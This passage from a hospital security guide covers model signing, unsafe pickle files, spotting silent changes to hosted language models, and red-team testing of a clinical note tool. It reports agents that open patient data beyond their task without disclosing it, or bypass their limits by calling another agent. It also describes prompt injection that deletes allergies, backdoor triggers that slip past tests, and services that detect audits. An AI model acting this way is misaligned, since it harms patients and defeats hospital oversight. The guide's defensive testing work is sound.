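Anyone who steals a supplier's signing key can sign a malicious model in the supplier's name. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the supplier's training system proves its identity and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. A public log records the signature, and hospitals can still verify it after the certificate expires. An intruder who takes over the training system could presumably get a certificate in the same way. The log would record the unauthorized signature, but this only helps if somebody at the supplier reads the log. The signature algorithm may also need replacing,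 as with TLS certificates.

If the supplier released version 3.2 to fix a serious flaw, an intruder could bring the flaw back by reinstalling version 3.1, whose signature is still valid. The hospital therefore needs its own list of currently approved versions, and the checking program should reject everything else.

### Models that someone has converted

Hospitals that download a language model often run a quantised copy, which stores the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. The developer may have signed the original weights, but the quantised file often comes from someone else, and its hash can't match the original's.

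In principle, a hospital could repeat the conversion and see whether it gets the same file. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of such files on Hugging Face in August 2026 and found that none recorded everything needed for this check. All of them omitted details of the build environment, such as compiler settings and processor type, which can slightly change how the software rounds the weights. By comparison, independent rebuilds reproduce more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux.

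This looks fixable. In a trial with four of the collections, Liu and Tsai reproduced none of the main 4-bit files from the published information alone. When they added two missing details, they reproduced seven of eight target files exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another.

A signature from whoever converted the model doesn't solve the problem, because a dishonest converter can sign a tampered file. The safest course is for the hospital to download the developer's signed original, convert it in-house, test the result and sign that. This still fails if an attacker designed the original so that an honest conversion triggers bad behaviour. Liu and Tsai exclude this type of attack from what their method can detect. The stroke model's supplier can avoid the issue by signing the exact file that the hospital will run.

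### Files that run code when loaded

Some model files are dangerous to open. Pickle, the Python programming language's built-in format for saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding them, and those instructions can call almost any function on the computer. An attacker can therefore hide a program in a model file, and the program will run as soon as the hospital loads the file. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have found pickle models on Hugging Face that steal credentials or give an attacker remote control.

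SafeTensors is a safer format because it holds only the model's weights and no executable code. Malicious weights can still produce wrong answers, but opening the file won't give an attacker control of the server. But in March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads still contained pickle files, and 21% had only pickle files. The share may have fallen since, and commercial medical products may differ.

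The tools for making pickle safer all have gaps. Scanners check for known dangerous functions, but Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners. Restricted loaders allow only functions on an approved list, but the standard loader blocked at least one model in 15.4% of the 1,426 pickle-only repositories tested. PickleBall, the same researchers' tool, identifies which functions a model legitimately needs. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their test, but also a fifth of the 252 harmless ones.

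A hospital that runs only a few models doesn't need such a tool. It can require SafeTensors in the purchase specification. If a supplier can deliver only pickle, the hospital should verify the signature before loading the file, because a check afterwards comes too late.

Converting an existing pickle file normally involves loading it, so the conversion should happen on an isolated machine. It also changes the file's hash, so the supplier has to sign the new file. Developers have reported loading errors and worse model performance after conversion (*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, 2025), so the hospital has to test the converted model again. It should then delete the old pickle file so that no one can load it.

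### Approving an update

Suppose the supplier offers version 3.2 of the stroke model, and the release notes mention only "bug fixes and stability improvements". The hospital can compare the manifests of the old and new versions before installing the update. If the hash of the weights file is different, the model has changed, or at least the way it is stored has, and the supplier should explain why.

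Next, staff install the update in a test environment, a copy of the system that doesn't affect patients. They check that images still arrive and alerts still go out. They then run both versions on the same stored local scans with known diagnoses and examine every scan on which the versions disagree. A small test can miss a real decline. If the new version finds 90 of 100 blocked arteries, its true sensitivity could plausibly be between about 83% and 94%.

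The FDA recommends that manufacturers compare each new version with the original as well as with the previous one. Hospitals should do the same. If five updates each lowered sensitivity by two percentage points, every comparison with the previous version might look acceptable even though sensitivity had dropped from 90% to 80%.

Updates can undo security settings, so staff should also compare the settings before and after each update, including the cutoff, user accounts, encryption, logging and open network ports. An update might leave the cutoff unchanged but stop sending logs to the security team and re-enable the supplier's maintenance account. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends checking in the test environment and again immediately after installation on the live server, where the result can differ.

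Once the business owner and IT have approved the update, the hospital signs a new manifest for its local settings, adds version 3.2 to its approved list and installs it at a quiet time. It takes version 3.1 off the list but keeps a complete copy, including software, settings and manifest, because old weights may not run with new software. Staff should practise going back to version 3.1 in the test environment. Restoring it requires someone to deliberately put it back on the list, which also stops an intruder from restoring it unnoticed.

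Keeping more than one earlier version is worthwhile, because if a poisoned model has been in use for a year, the version before the latest update is probably poisoned too.

The council's guide covers products from outside suppliers and excludes AI that a hospital develops itself. A commercial model that a hospital adjusts doesn't fit fully into either category. Once staff retrain the model on local data, the supplier's signature no longer matches it, and the hospital has to sign and test the model as a supplier would.

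### Do medical suppliers sign their models?

There seem to be no published figures on this. The best evidence of adoption comes from outside medicine. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, and CoSAI's guidance describes NGC as the first major model hub to do so. NVIDIA helped write both the standard and the guidance, so its example shows that signing is practical for a large company but not that others have adopted it.

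Regulators may push device manufacturers towards this kind of verification. Hogan Lovells, a law firm that advises manufacturers, has noticed a "dramatic increase" in the FDA's cybersecurity questions about AI devices (*FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*). The FDA's recommendations include cryptographic integrity checks, although the firm's example is hashing the training data, not the finished model.

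If the supplier doesn't sign the model's files, the hospital can. On the day testing ends, staff can use free software to compute a hash of every file and sign the list of hashes with the hospital's own key. Checking the files against this list can't show that they arrived as the supplier made them, but it will reveal any later change, including a new cutoff.

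## How can a hospital detect changes in a model the supplier hosts?

The note tool's language model runs on Company B's servers, so the hospital has no file to hash. It can only send text and read what comes back. If somebody changes the model, the hospital finds out only if the supplier tells it or if staff notice that the tool behaves differently.

### Version names

A model API usually returns the name of the model that answered. Some names always refer to a single release, while others are aliases for whichever release the company currently recommends. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's alias `deepseek-chat` stayed the same for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

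A review of the public documentation of nine companies that offer model APIs found that all nine had versioned names, but only five documented a name that a customer could keep fixed to one version, and only two published a list of which release each alias points to. Eight kept a changelog, though these covered launches and prices better than changes to existing models. A hospital should therefore ask whether the supplier's software uses a fixed name or an alias. The word "unknown" beside Company B's version in the AIBOM suggests an alias.

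A fixed name prevents surprise upgrades if Company B honours it, but the name is only text that Company B's server adds to the answer. None of the nine companies gave outsiders a way to confirm that the named model was the one running. The name also doesn't identify the software around the model. In 2025, infrastructure faults at Anthropic made Claude's answers worse for weeks, affecting 16% of requests to one model at the peak. Three times that year, a rogue employee or a bad update altered the standing instructions of Grok on X. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites both companies' incidents as reasons to monitor behaviour.

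Hardware attestation would give the hospital better evidence than a model name. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a small language model in a graphics processor's protected mode, which reduced throughput by under 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15% with one. The slowdown looks bearable, but Company B would have to offer attestation, and a hospital can't force it to.

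### Sending the same cases again

The main way to detect a change is to send the model the same reference cases at intervals and compare the outputs with a stored baseline. This is simplest when the model gives the same output for the same input. If the hospital had bought a hosted version of the stroke model, staff would send it 50 stored, de-identified scans when acceptance testing ended, and record each score and whether it triggered an alert. They would then send the same scans every night.

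A model of this kind generally gives the same scan the same score, apart from tiny rounding differences. The hospital can measure those differences by resubmitting the same scans for a week. After that, it can detect a change without statistics. If a scan has scored 0.81 for months and then scores 0.77, something between the upload and the score has changed.

A changed cutoff affects only the alerts, so the test has to compare alerts as well as scores and include some scans that score close to the cutoff. It should also include scans with small blockages, blurred scans and scans from the oldest machine, because a retrained model can get worse on these while improving on clear cases.

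Language models are harder to test because their answers vary. They generate text in tokens, which are words or parts of words (unrelated to access tokens), and normally choose each one partly at random. The API's temperature setting controls how random the choice is, but setting it to zero doesn't make the answers fully repeatable. Cai and colleagues sent 100 queries to several API services at that setting and to their own copies of the same two models, and the outputs never matched exactly. One cause is that a server processes several customers' requests together, and the number of requests slightly changes how the arithmetic rounds. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks and therefore the rest of the answer.

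For the note tool, the hospital can script 20 fictional visits and have staff act them out. Each visit contains facts that the draft must include, such as a penicillin allergy or that the patient denied chest pain. Suppose the allergy appeared in 98 of 100 drafts at baseline and appears in 88 of 100 now. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 100 comparisons, so the hospital should investigate. But if staff check 20 facts and treat any gap that chance would produce less than once in 20 comparisons as a warning, they can expect about one false warning each time they run the test.

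### A statistical test for answers that vary

Checking chosen facts misses changes that nobody thought to look for. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that compares whole answers. A hospital could use a version of it like this:

1. Send 25 prompts ten times each and store the 250 answers as the baseline.
2. Some time later, send the same prompts ten times each again.
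3. Count how many positions in each pair of answers have the same character. If nothing has changed, a new answer should resemble the old answers to that prompt as much as it resembles the other new ones.
4. Mix the old and new answers to each prompt, deal them at random into two groups, and calculate the difference between the groups. Repeat this 1,000 times.
5. If the real difference is larger than at least 990 of the shuffled ones, report a change. This gives a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

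In simulations with ten answers per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the median detection rate was 77.4% for models that had been compressed or watermarked (given a hidden statistical mark in their text). In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints (addresses at which a company offers a particular model), all serving versions of Meta's Llama, whose weights are public. Eleven gave answers that differed measurably from those of the original model. Each audit cost less than $1. The differences don't show that anyone had secretly swapped in a cheaper model, because running the same weights in a different way can also change the answers.

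Complete replacements are the easiest changes to detect. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) reports a test that used 250 requests per audit and distinguished honest service from all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 models as another.

Small or partial changes are much harder to detect. Cai and colleagues used the same kind of test as Gao and colleagues. It usually missed compressed versions of smaller models, and for larger models it did no better than chance when only 20% of the answers came from the compressed version. Accuracy scores did not help either, as one compressed model scored 77.8% on a general knowledge benchmark, against 78.2% for the original.

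A change that barely affects exam scores may not matter much to a hospital, but a similar score on general knowledge doesn't show that the model still records allergies. A sensitive test is most useful for deciding when to run the clinical cases, which are slower but show whether the change matters.

### Tracking token probabilities

A language model gives every possible token a probability before it picks one. Some APIs report the highest of these probabilities, which carry far more information than the chosen token alone. For example, a model might answer "yes" both before and after an update while its probability for "yes" falls from 0.81 to 0.74.

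*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends a model the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply. The reported probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the method averages them over many requests and compares the averages from different periods. In laboratory tests, it could often detect a single step of extra training.

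They then checked 189 endpoints every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. At the prices of a then-current OpenAI model, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. The researchers could not confirm the suspected changes because they had no independent record of what had changed. The method works only where the API returns probabilities, which 23% of reachable endpoints on one large marketplace did.

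In 2026 Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues removed that requirement. They searched for short prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely output. With the temperature at zero, the model sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change in the weights tends to break the tie, so that only one appears. The team followed 53 endpoints for 23 days, sending up to five of these prompts three times a day each, and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public changelog entry recording that the host had redirected an old model's name to an entirely different model. An hourly check would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. The endpoints were among the cheapest on the market, so they may change more often than the ones hospital suppliers use.

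*API-TAIL* (October 2026) covers services that replace the model for only some requests. Its method scores how surprising each answer would be if it came from the claimed model, adjusts for settings that shift all the answers together, and counts the answers that still look odd. With 200 requests, it detected replacement of 10% of the traffic at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 settings tested. An audit cost under $0.16 in API charges. Older tests, calibrated to allow for the same range of settings an honest service might use, detected none of the 10% replacements.

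In one of the other three settings, where the replacement was the same model's previous release running on its developer's own platform with default settings, the detection rate was zero. Even when the previous release answered a quarter of the requests, the test detected it only 7% of the time. An accidental return to the previous release is a change a hospital might face. The method also requires a local copy of the claimed model's weights, so a hospital can't use it on a closed model.

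Most of these methods require direct access to the model's API. The hospital has only the note tool, which adds its own instructions and doesn't let users limit the output to one token or set the temperature. The supplier has direct access and, at these prices, should check Company B's model every hour. The hospital can ask for the results and run its own invented patient visits through the whole product, which tests the supplier's instructions and filters as well as the model.

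### How many cases does a test need?

Detecting that a model has changed takes far fewer cases than showing that it has become less accurate. Suppose the stroke model's sensitivity (the share of blocked arteries it finds) falls from 90% to 85%. The hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting this, and uses the usual 5% two-sided significance level. If it compares different patients in two periods, the number of positive cases it needs in each period is roughly:

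(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 680

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The middle bracket measures how much the two results would vary by chance, and 0.05 is the fall in sensitivity. A hospital that sees ten blocked arteries a month would need more than five and a half years to collect 680 cases, and the same again for the second period.

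Reusing the same cases usually greatly reduces the number the hospital needs. A new set of patients may happen to include more small, hard-to-see blockages, and the test must allow for this. Reusing the scans keeps the difficulty constant, and only the scans on which the model's result changes matter. If, out of every 100 blockages, the changed model misses 7 that it used to find and finds 2 that it used to miss, the hospital needs about 280 cases. If it misses 5 that it used to find and finds no new ones, about 155 are enough. The reduction disappears if the two versions' mistakes are unrelated, but versions of one model tend to miss the same difficult scans.

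Fixed cases can't show whether the model still works well for the patients now arriving, so the hospital also has to monitor live results. Waiting for 680 confirmed strokes isn't practical. The Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests tracking how often users override the AI and how its confidence scores are distributed. Both measures can be updated faster than sensitivity because they use every scan, not just the strokes. They are indirect signs, though, because a busy month with sicker patients will change them too. A supplier could pool confirmed cases from 50 hospitals and measure sensitivity directly within a few months.

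### How many false alarms?

A daily test with a 1% false-alarm rate produces an average of 3.65 false alarms a year. With 20 products the hospital would get 73, more than one a week, and staff would probably stop taking them seriously. In *API-TAIL*, the highest false-alarm rate for any honest endpoint was 6.9%, which would mean about 25 false alarms a year from a single product tested daily.

Staff can reduce false alarms by repeating a failed test with fresh answers before they call anyone. If the two results were independent, both would fail by chance on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. They aren't quite independent, because both tests use the same baseline. An unrepresentative baseline makes every later test more likely to fail, and collecting more answers for the baseline reduces that risk.

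The second test also misses some real changes. If each test detects 77% of changes, only about 60% will show up in both. This matters less than it seems, because a lasting change can still be detected when the test is repeated the next day.

Another approach is to add up evidence over several checks. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends 800 very short requests at each check and raises an alarm once the accumulated evidence passes a threshold. In trials with hourly checks, it detected a new model, a compressed model and a change of server software at the next check. A small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 checks to detect. This suits monitoring for gradual changes, but if a stroke model suddenly stops sending alerts, the hospital needs a simple rule that raises an alarm the first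 time this happens.

### What these tests miss

Test cases reveal a backdoor only if one of them contains its trigger. If the note tool drops allergies only when a referral letter mentions a particular clinic, the invented visits will produce correct drafts every night unless one mentions that clinic. Tracking token probabilities might reveal that somebody replaced the weights to insert the backdoor, because retraining tends to shift the probabilities for ordinary prompts as well. It can't reveal a backdoor that was already there when the hospital recorded its baseline. It also can't reveal a trigger that the attacker put in the supplier's own software instead of the weights, because the model's probabilities wouldn't change.

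A service can also recognise test traffic. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest company could spot well-known test questions, send them to the genuine model and use a cheaper one for everything else. The same 20 visits arriving from one account at 2 a.m. every night would be just as easy to spot. To make tests less conspicuous, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes prompts that look like normal traffic, but according to *DiFR* (2025), its method typically needs about 100 answers per prompt from a local copy of the model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) asks everyday questions and measures how often each one-token answer comes up. A company would find these frequencies hard to fake without imitating the whole model.

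Deliberate cheating is probably rare among companies that want to keep hospital customers. A more common problem is caching, where a service saves money by storing an answer and returning it when the same or a similar question comes in. The hospital could then receive an old draft from a model that has since been replaced. Varying the names, dates and small talk in the invented visits reduces both problems. Staff still have to label the invented patients clearly in the EHR, because otherwise somebody may try to book them an appointment, but that label could make the test detectable.

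Harmless changes can also set off false alarms, because new graphics processors or server software can alter a model's answers without making them worse. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues monitored several companies that hosted the same public model. Nearly every check of one company triggered an alarm, while checks of the model's own developer triggered none. A hospital whose supplier used the company with frequent alarms would have to make its test less sensitive, so that it caught only large changes.

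The hospital also needs permission to run these tests. Six of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample either forbid benchmarking or ban competing uses in terms broad enough to discourage it. A hospital checking its own note tool isn't a competitor, but a contract that explicitly permits the tests is safer than relying on that argument.

### Finding the cause of an alarm

Comparing the fixed cases with live results narrows down the cause.

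| Fixed cases | Live results | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|
| Changed on the date in the release notes | Usually changed too | Announced update |
| Unchanged | Suddenly worse for one scanner, clinic or type of data | Data fault |
| Unchanged | Slowly worse | Drift |
| Changed without notice | Changed or not | Unannounced update, new hardware or tampering |

Drift can't change the model's scores on the stored scans, because both the model and the scans are the same as before. If those scores match last year's but radiologists override the model more and more often, the patients, the equipment or clinical practice must have changed.

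In mammography, for example, Google's AI system ran at 12 British screening sites without influencing care, and its threshold needed resetting because the data there differed from the earlier data, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. The mammography machines may contribute to such problems. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 systems in the UK and found differences in image processing, dose and software versions, although it didn't measure their effect on AI. Staff should check whether anyone has updated the scanner before they attribute a problem to the model.

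A data fault usually starts abruptly and affects one source. For example, the medication list might stop loading, so that the note tool's drafts leave out every drug. The same fault will appear in the drafts for the invented visits if the tool fetches their data through the same EHR connection. It helps to include a few invented visits in which the patient says everything aloud, because those drafts should stay correct when the connection fails.

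Hospitals still need to check a model after an announced update. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* notes that regular updates are normal for approved AI products that read mammograms. But the release notes may not explain a change in the outputs, for example if they mention only a new font and the drafts now leave out negative findings. An attacker might also tamper with the model on the day of an update, when everyone expects the outputs to change.

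The last row of the table is the hardest to resolve, because outputs alone can't distinguish tampering from a well-meant upgrade. These steps would be a sensible order of work:

1. Repeat the test with fresh answers.
2. Save the prompts, outputs, times, returned version names and access logs before anyone deletes them.
3. Check the hospital's own settings and accounts for recent changes.
4. Ask the supplier what changed, who approved it and when, and whether Company B confirms it.
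5. Ask other hospitals whether they saw the same thing. A change everywhere at the same hour suggests a release. A change at one hospital suggests a local setting or an attack on that customer's account.

The supplier may not explain a suspected change. When Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues asked four companies about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details, though one of these added that it makes changes regularly. Leshin and colleagues did get an explanation from the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. A hospital with a contract has more influence over a supplier than an outside researcher does. Until the supplier gives an explanation that fits the evidence, the hospital should treat the alarm as a possible security incident.

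### What to do in the meantime

An investigation can take days, and patients still need care during that time. The HSCC guide recommends responding in stages, starting with rate limits, then restricting inputs and outputs, then reducing functions, and finally shutting the system down. It also recommends planning how to continue care at each stage. Assuming the note tool has gained the feature that queues orders, its plan might look like this.

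| Step | What the hospital does | How care continues |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Allows drafts only in a few clinics that have agreed to check them closely | Other clinicians type or dictate their notes |
| Restricted inputs and outputs | Stops the tool from reading outside letters and removes drug doses from its drafts | Clinicians read the letters and enter doses themselves |
| Reduced functions | Turns off order queuing and withdraws permission to write to the EHR | Clinicians place orders by hand and copy in any text they want |
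| Shutdown | Cancels the tool's tokens and disables its client ID | Everyone writes their own notes, with longer appointments or extra clerical help |

The hospital doesn't have to take these steps in order. If somebody has stolen the tool's credentials, limiting the number of drafts achieves very little, and the hospital should shut the tool down immediately. The guide advises suspending a product whenever the risk of harm outweighs the benefit of keeping it running.

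The order also doesn't suit every product. A rate limit on the stroke model would leave some scans unscored, and a radiologist might take a missing alert to mean that the scan is clear. A better first step is for radiologists to read head scans in order of arrival and treat the model's alerts only as a reason to read a scan sooner. A false alert then wastes a few minutes, and if the model misses a stroke, the patient is no worse off than before the hospital had the model. This requires enough radiologists on the night shift, which the hospital has to arrange in advance.

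Somebody must have the authority to make these decisions at night. For hospitals with fewer than 200 beds, the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) suggests a liaison, possibly part-time, to coordinate AI governance among existing committees. The liaison will not be available overnight, so the hospital should also authorise whoever is on call to switch a product off.

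Staff also have to find the patients whom the change may have affected since the product last passed a test. If the note tool writes 400 drafts a day, staff would have about 400 to recheck with daily testing but could have 12,000 with monthly testing. Clinicians can't reread 12,000 notes, so they would have to start by looking for the most dangerous errors, such as a draft that leaves out an allergy listed in the patient's chart.

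### When the old version is gone

A hospital can reinstall the previous version of a model that runs on its own server, but the previous version of a hosted model may no longer be available to customers. The HSCC guide advises hospitals to negotiate at least 12 to 18 months' notice before a product is retired, but the note tool's supplier can't promise that for a model that belongs to Company B.

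Another host may still offer the old model for a while. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, and Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later, according to Abraham and Bucknall. The supplier could switch hosts to gain time, provided the new host signs a business associate agreement. The hospital would still have to run its reference cases, because the new host may add different filters or store the weights at lower precision.

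If nobody offers the old version, the hospital has to evaluate the new one as if it were a new product. The stored baseline is then the only record of how the old model behaved. Staff can send the same cases to the new model and compare the outputs, but they can no longer test the old model on other cases. It therefore makes sense to collect a larger baseline as soon as Company B announces a retirement, with several hundred cases where possible and extra examples from patient groups that the original set covered poorly.

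The new model might do worse on some of these cases. The supplier may be able to fix that with different instructions or a new cutoff, and the hospital can keep the affected functions off until the results recover. If they don't, the hospital has to accept a less useful tool, switch to a competitor's product or go without. Going without a note-drafting tool is expensive and unpopular but safe. A hospital that has reduced its night radiology staff because of a hosted stroke model is in a much worse position. For a product like that, it is worth paying more for a model that the hospital or the supplier can keep running on its own machines after the company that made it has stopped offering it.

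## What does a penetration test of a clinical AI product involve?

Nightly reference cases can show that the note tool has changed, but not that it already had a serious weakness when the hospital approved it. To find such a weakness, testers have to attack the tool, with permission and in a setup where they can't harm a patient.

### Four kinds of test

| Test | Question it answers | Possible result for the note tool |
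|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Does the product contain publicly known flaws? | The server runs an outdated library |
| Penetration test | What can an attacker reach by exploiting the product's weaknesses? | A tester with a receptionist's login reads any patient's transcript |
| Adversarial testing of the model | Can someone make the model misbehave? | Text in a referral letter removes an allergy from the draft |
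| Clinical validation | How well does the product work for ordinary patients? | 2% of drafts leave out an allergy |

A scanner compares software versions and settings with lists of known flaws. It is quick and cheap, but it can report a hundred flaws without showing whether an attacker could use any of them. A penetration tester tries to use such flaws, often combining several small weaknesses to reach something valuable.

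Adversarial testing of a model is often called red teaming. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) distinguishes it from expert rating, in which clinicians score a model's answers for accuracy, safety and usefulness. Red teamers try to get around the model's safety rules, so their results don't show how often the product fails in normal use. Likewise, even excellent clinical validation results don't show how well the product withstands an attack.

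The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends AI red teaming in addition to a traditional penetration test for products rated High or Critical in its scheme. Its suggested tests include prompt injection, extracting patient data, inducing harmful recommendations and getting the product to open records it isn't authorized to access. The note tool is rated only Medium, so a hospital that followed this advice exactly would skip both the red teaming and the penetration test. That would be a mistake, given how much the tool can read and write.

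### Permission and planning

A hospital can authorise attacks only on its own servers and accounts. For the note tool, the testers need written permission from the hospital, the supplier and the cloud company that hosts the supplier's servers. Large cloud companies often publish rules on what customers may test without asking. Company B, which runs the language model, should agree too, because it may otherwise block an account that keeps sending attacks. Testing without permission can be a crime, even if well meant, and may breach a contract that bans reverse engineering.

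The permission letter names the testers, the dates, the systems and the accounts they may use. It also lists forbidden methods, such as flooding a server with requests, and gives a contact at each organisation available by phone at any hour.

Next comes the threat model. The Health Sector Coordinating Council has a template that asks, for each threat, for a healthcare scenario, its likelihood and impact, the existing controls and the remaining risk. For the note tool, the hospital might list five possible attackers:

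- a stranger who can send the hospital a letter;
- a patient or visitor who speaks during a recorded visit;
- a member of staff who is curious about a neighbour's chart;
- another customer of the same supplier;
- a thief with a clinician's phone.

The testers then start with the access each of these people would have, so they don't spend a week on an attack that only the supplier's chief engineer could carry out.

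Testers can use two public lists to check the threat model for missing threats. One is ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI. The council's template has a column for ATLAS reference numbers but leaves it blank for prompt injection and excessive agency, which are probably the most important threats to the note tool, so testers should consult the catalogue itself. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the catalogue now comes out monthly and that a recent project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. The hospital group HCA Healthcare was among the contributors. The release of 27 May has 16 tactics, or attackers' goals, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. Because the catalogue changes so often, the test report should state which release the testers used.

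The other list is the Top 10 for LLM Applications from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. OWASP (2026) published the current edition in August. SC Media gives the order:

1. prompt injection
2. sensitive information disclosure
3. excessive agency
4. supply chain risks
5. data and model poisoning
6. unbounded consumption
7. misinformation
8. hidden context exposure
9. vector and embedding weaknesses
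10. improper output handling

The council's mapping of these risks to healthcare dates from May and uses the 2025 numbers, so "LLM06" there is excessive agency, now third.

OWASP based its ranking partly on experts' opinions and partly on records of thousands of incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection wouldn't have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says few successful attacks reach a public database because companies work hard to stop them. That may be true, but the figures would look the same if few criminals had tried. A tester should use the list to check for gaps and base the order of work on the threat model.

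### A copy with invented patients

Testing the live product could hurt someone. A letter planted by testers might change a real patient's note, and a false order might reach the pharmacy before they can cancel it. A false alert from the stroke model could call a team away from a patient who needs it. Some effects also outlast the test, because an injection stored in a model's memory or document collection affects every later interaction that reads it, according to Invicti, a web security company. Even a tester who changes nothing may see real charts, which can itself be a privacy breach.

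The testers therefore work on a copy. It has the same app version, model version, prompts, filters and access rules as the live product, but it has its own credentials and contains invented patients. It isn't connected to the pharmacy, the pagers or the system that sends messages to patients. Each invented patient has a unique, harmless detail, such as an odd name for a pet. If that detail appears in another patient's draft, the testers know whose data leaked. Staff restore the copy to its starting state between tests so that text planted in one test can't affect the results of a later one.

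A copy can still lead to something real, for example through a forgotten link to the live EHR. The testers agree beforehand to stop and phone the hospital if:

- they see data about a real patient or another customer;
- the live service slows down or behaves oddly;
- they find signs that a real intruder got there first.

In 2024, researchers at the security company Tenable tested a Microsoft service for building patient-facing chatbots. When they found identifiers that belonged to other customers, they stopped immediately and reported the flaw to Microsoft, according to SC Media's *Microsoft Azure AI assistants can be tricked to turn over patient data*.

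### Network, accounts and API

It makes sense to start with the ordinary software, because a hole there can make an attack on the model unnecessary. On the note tool, the testers would:

- present a false certificate;
- reuse an access token after it should have expired or after the user has logged out;
- use a valid token to request a patient whom it shouldn't cover;
- log in as one clinician and ask for another's drafts;
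- check whether the logs recorded each attempt.

Testers report a finding if the product allows an action that its access rules forbid, or if the logs fail to record such an action. The repairs are conventional, such as cancelling tokens at logout and checking permissions on the server instead of in the app.

Payatu's *The Hidden Risks of AI in MedTech And How to Fix Them* describes a security company's test of an unnamed health app. The app's session tokens still worked after logout, so anyone who got hold of the phone could have read the patient's chat history. The app was also vulnerable to prompt injection, but the token flaw would have exposed the chats even without that vulnerability.

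Testers can easily forget to check the logs. In October 2026 it emerged that certain configurations of MyChart, Epic's patient portal, let someone view records without leaving a trace in the audit trail. Epic found the problem by testing its own software with Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, according to PYMNTS's *Epic’s AI Security Test Exposes Untraceable Patient Data Access*. A hospital with such a configuration could have investigated a suspected snooper and closed the case because the log showed no improper access.

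### Attacks on the note tool's model

One successful attack on a language model shows only that the attack is possible. Testers have to repeat each attack and compare the results with those from the same case without the attack.

To test for **prompt injection** through a record, the testers plant text in 20 invented referral letters and have the tool draft each visit note ten times. They then repeat this with the original letters. Suppose a penicillin allergy is missing from 38 of the 200 drafts based on the altered letters and from 4 of the 200 based on the originals. The tool evidently omits the allergy occasionally without an attack, which is a matter for clinical validation, but the attack makes the omission about ten times as common.

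To test injection through speech, an actor playing a visitor says the planted sentence during a simulated visit. The test should include such attacks because, according to Invicti, the new OWASP text describes instructions hidden in audio, images and video as a growing and mostly undefended route of attack.

It counts as a finding if the planted text changes the medical content of the draft or makes the tool take an action, but not if it only slightly changes the writing style. A filter that blocks only the testers' exact wording doesn't fix the problem. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP advises assuming that somebody will eventually get past the model's instructions, and limiting what the model may do and where its output can go. For the missing allergy, that could mean a separate program that flags any allergy in the transcript that the draft leaves out.

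**Disclosure of other patients' data** is easier to detect with the invented pets. The testers open one patient's visit and try to get the tool to reveal something about another. If the other patient's pet is named in the draft even once, that counts as a finding. The database or the EHR should block access to the other patient's record, because no prompt can extract data the model never receives. This won't help if the model memorised real patients' data during training, in which case the supplier has to filter the outputs or retrain the model.

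Testers can often get a model to reveal its standing instructions as well. This is a minor finding unless the instructions contain a password or patient details, or the product's security depends on keeping them secret.

**Excessive permissions** rarely show in the draft. If the tool needs only the medication list but also opens the patient's psychiatric notes, the draft may look the same. The testers therefore have to compare the EHR's access log with what the task required, and any unnecessary access is a finding. They also try every action the token permits, including those the tool doesn't normally take.

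Hospital testers could borrow the design of *Accessed, never disclosed* (2026), a laboratory study of agents that open patient data without saying so. The study used nine tasks and 100 patients. Some requests were plain, while in others the user claimed to be a senior medical auditor or told the agent to fetch the full chart first. The standing instructions also varied, and one version told the agent to gather everything it could. There were 22,000 trials for each model and phrasing. A hospital could run a few hundred to learn whether a claim of authority makes its own agent open more patient data than it should.

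The fix is a token with narrower permissions. If several agents work together, the testers should also check whether one can get around its limits by calling another. The Health Sector Coordinating Council gives the example of a documentation agent that calls an administrative agent to change system settings.

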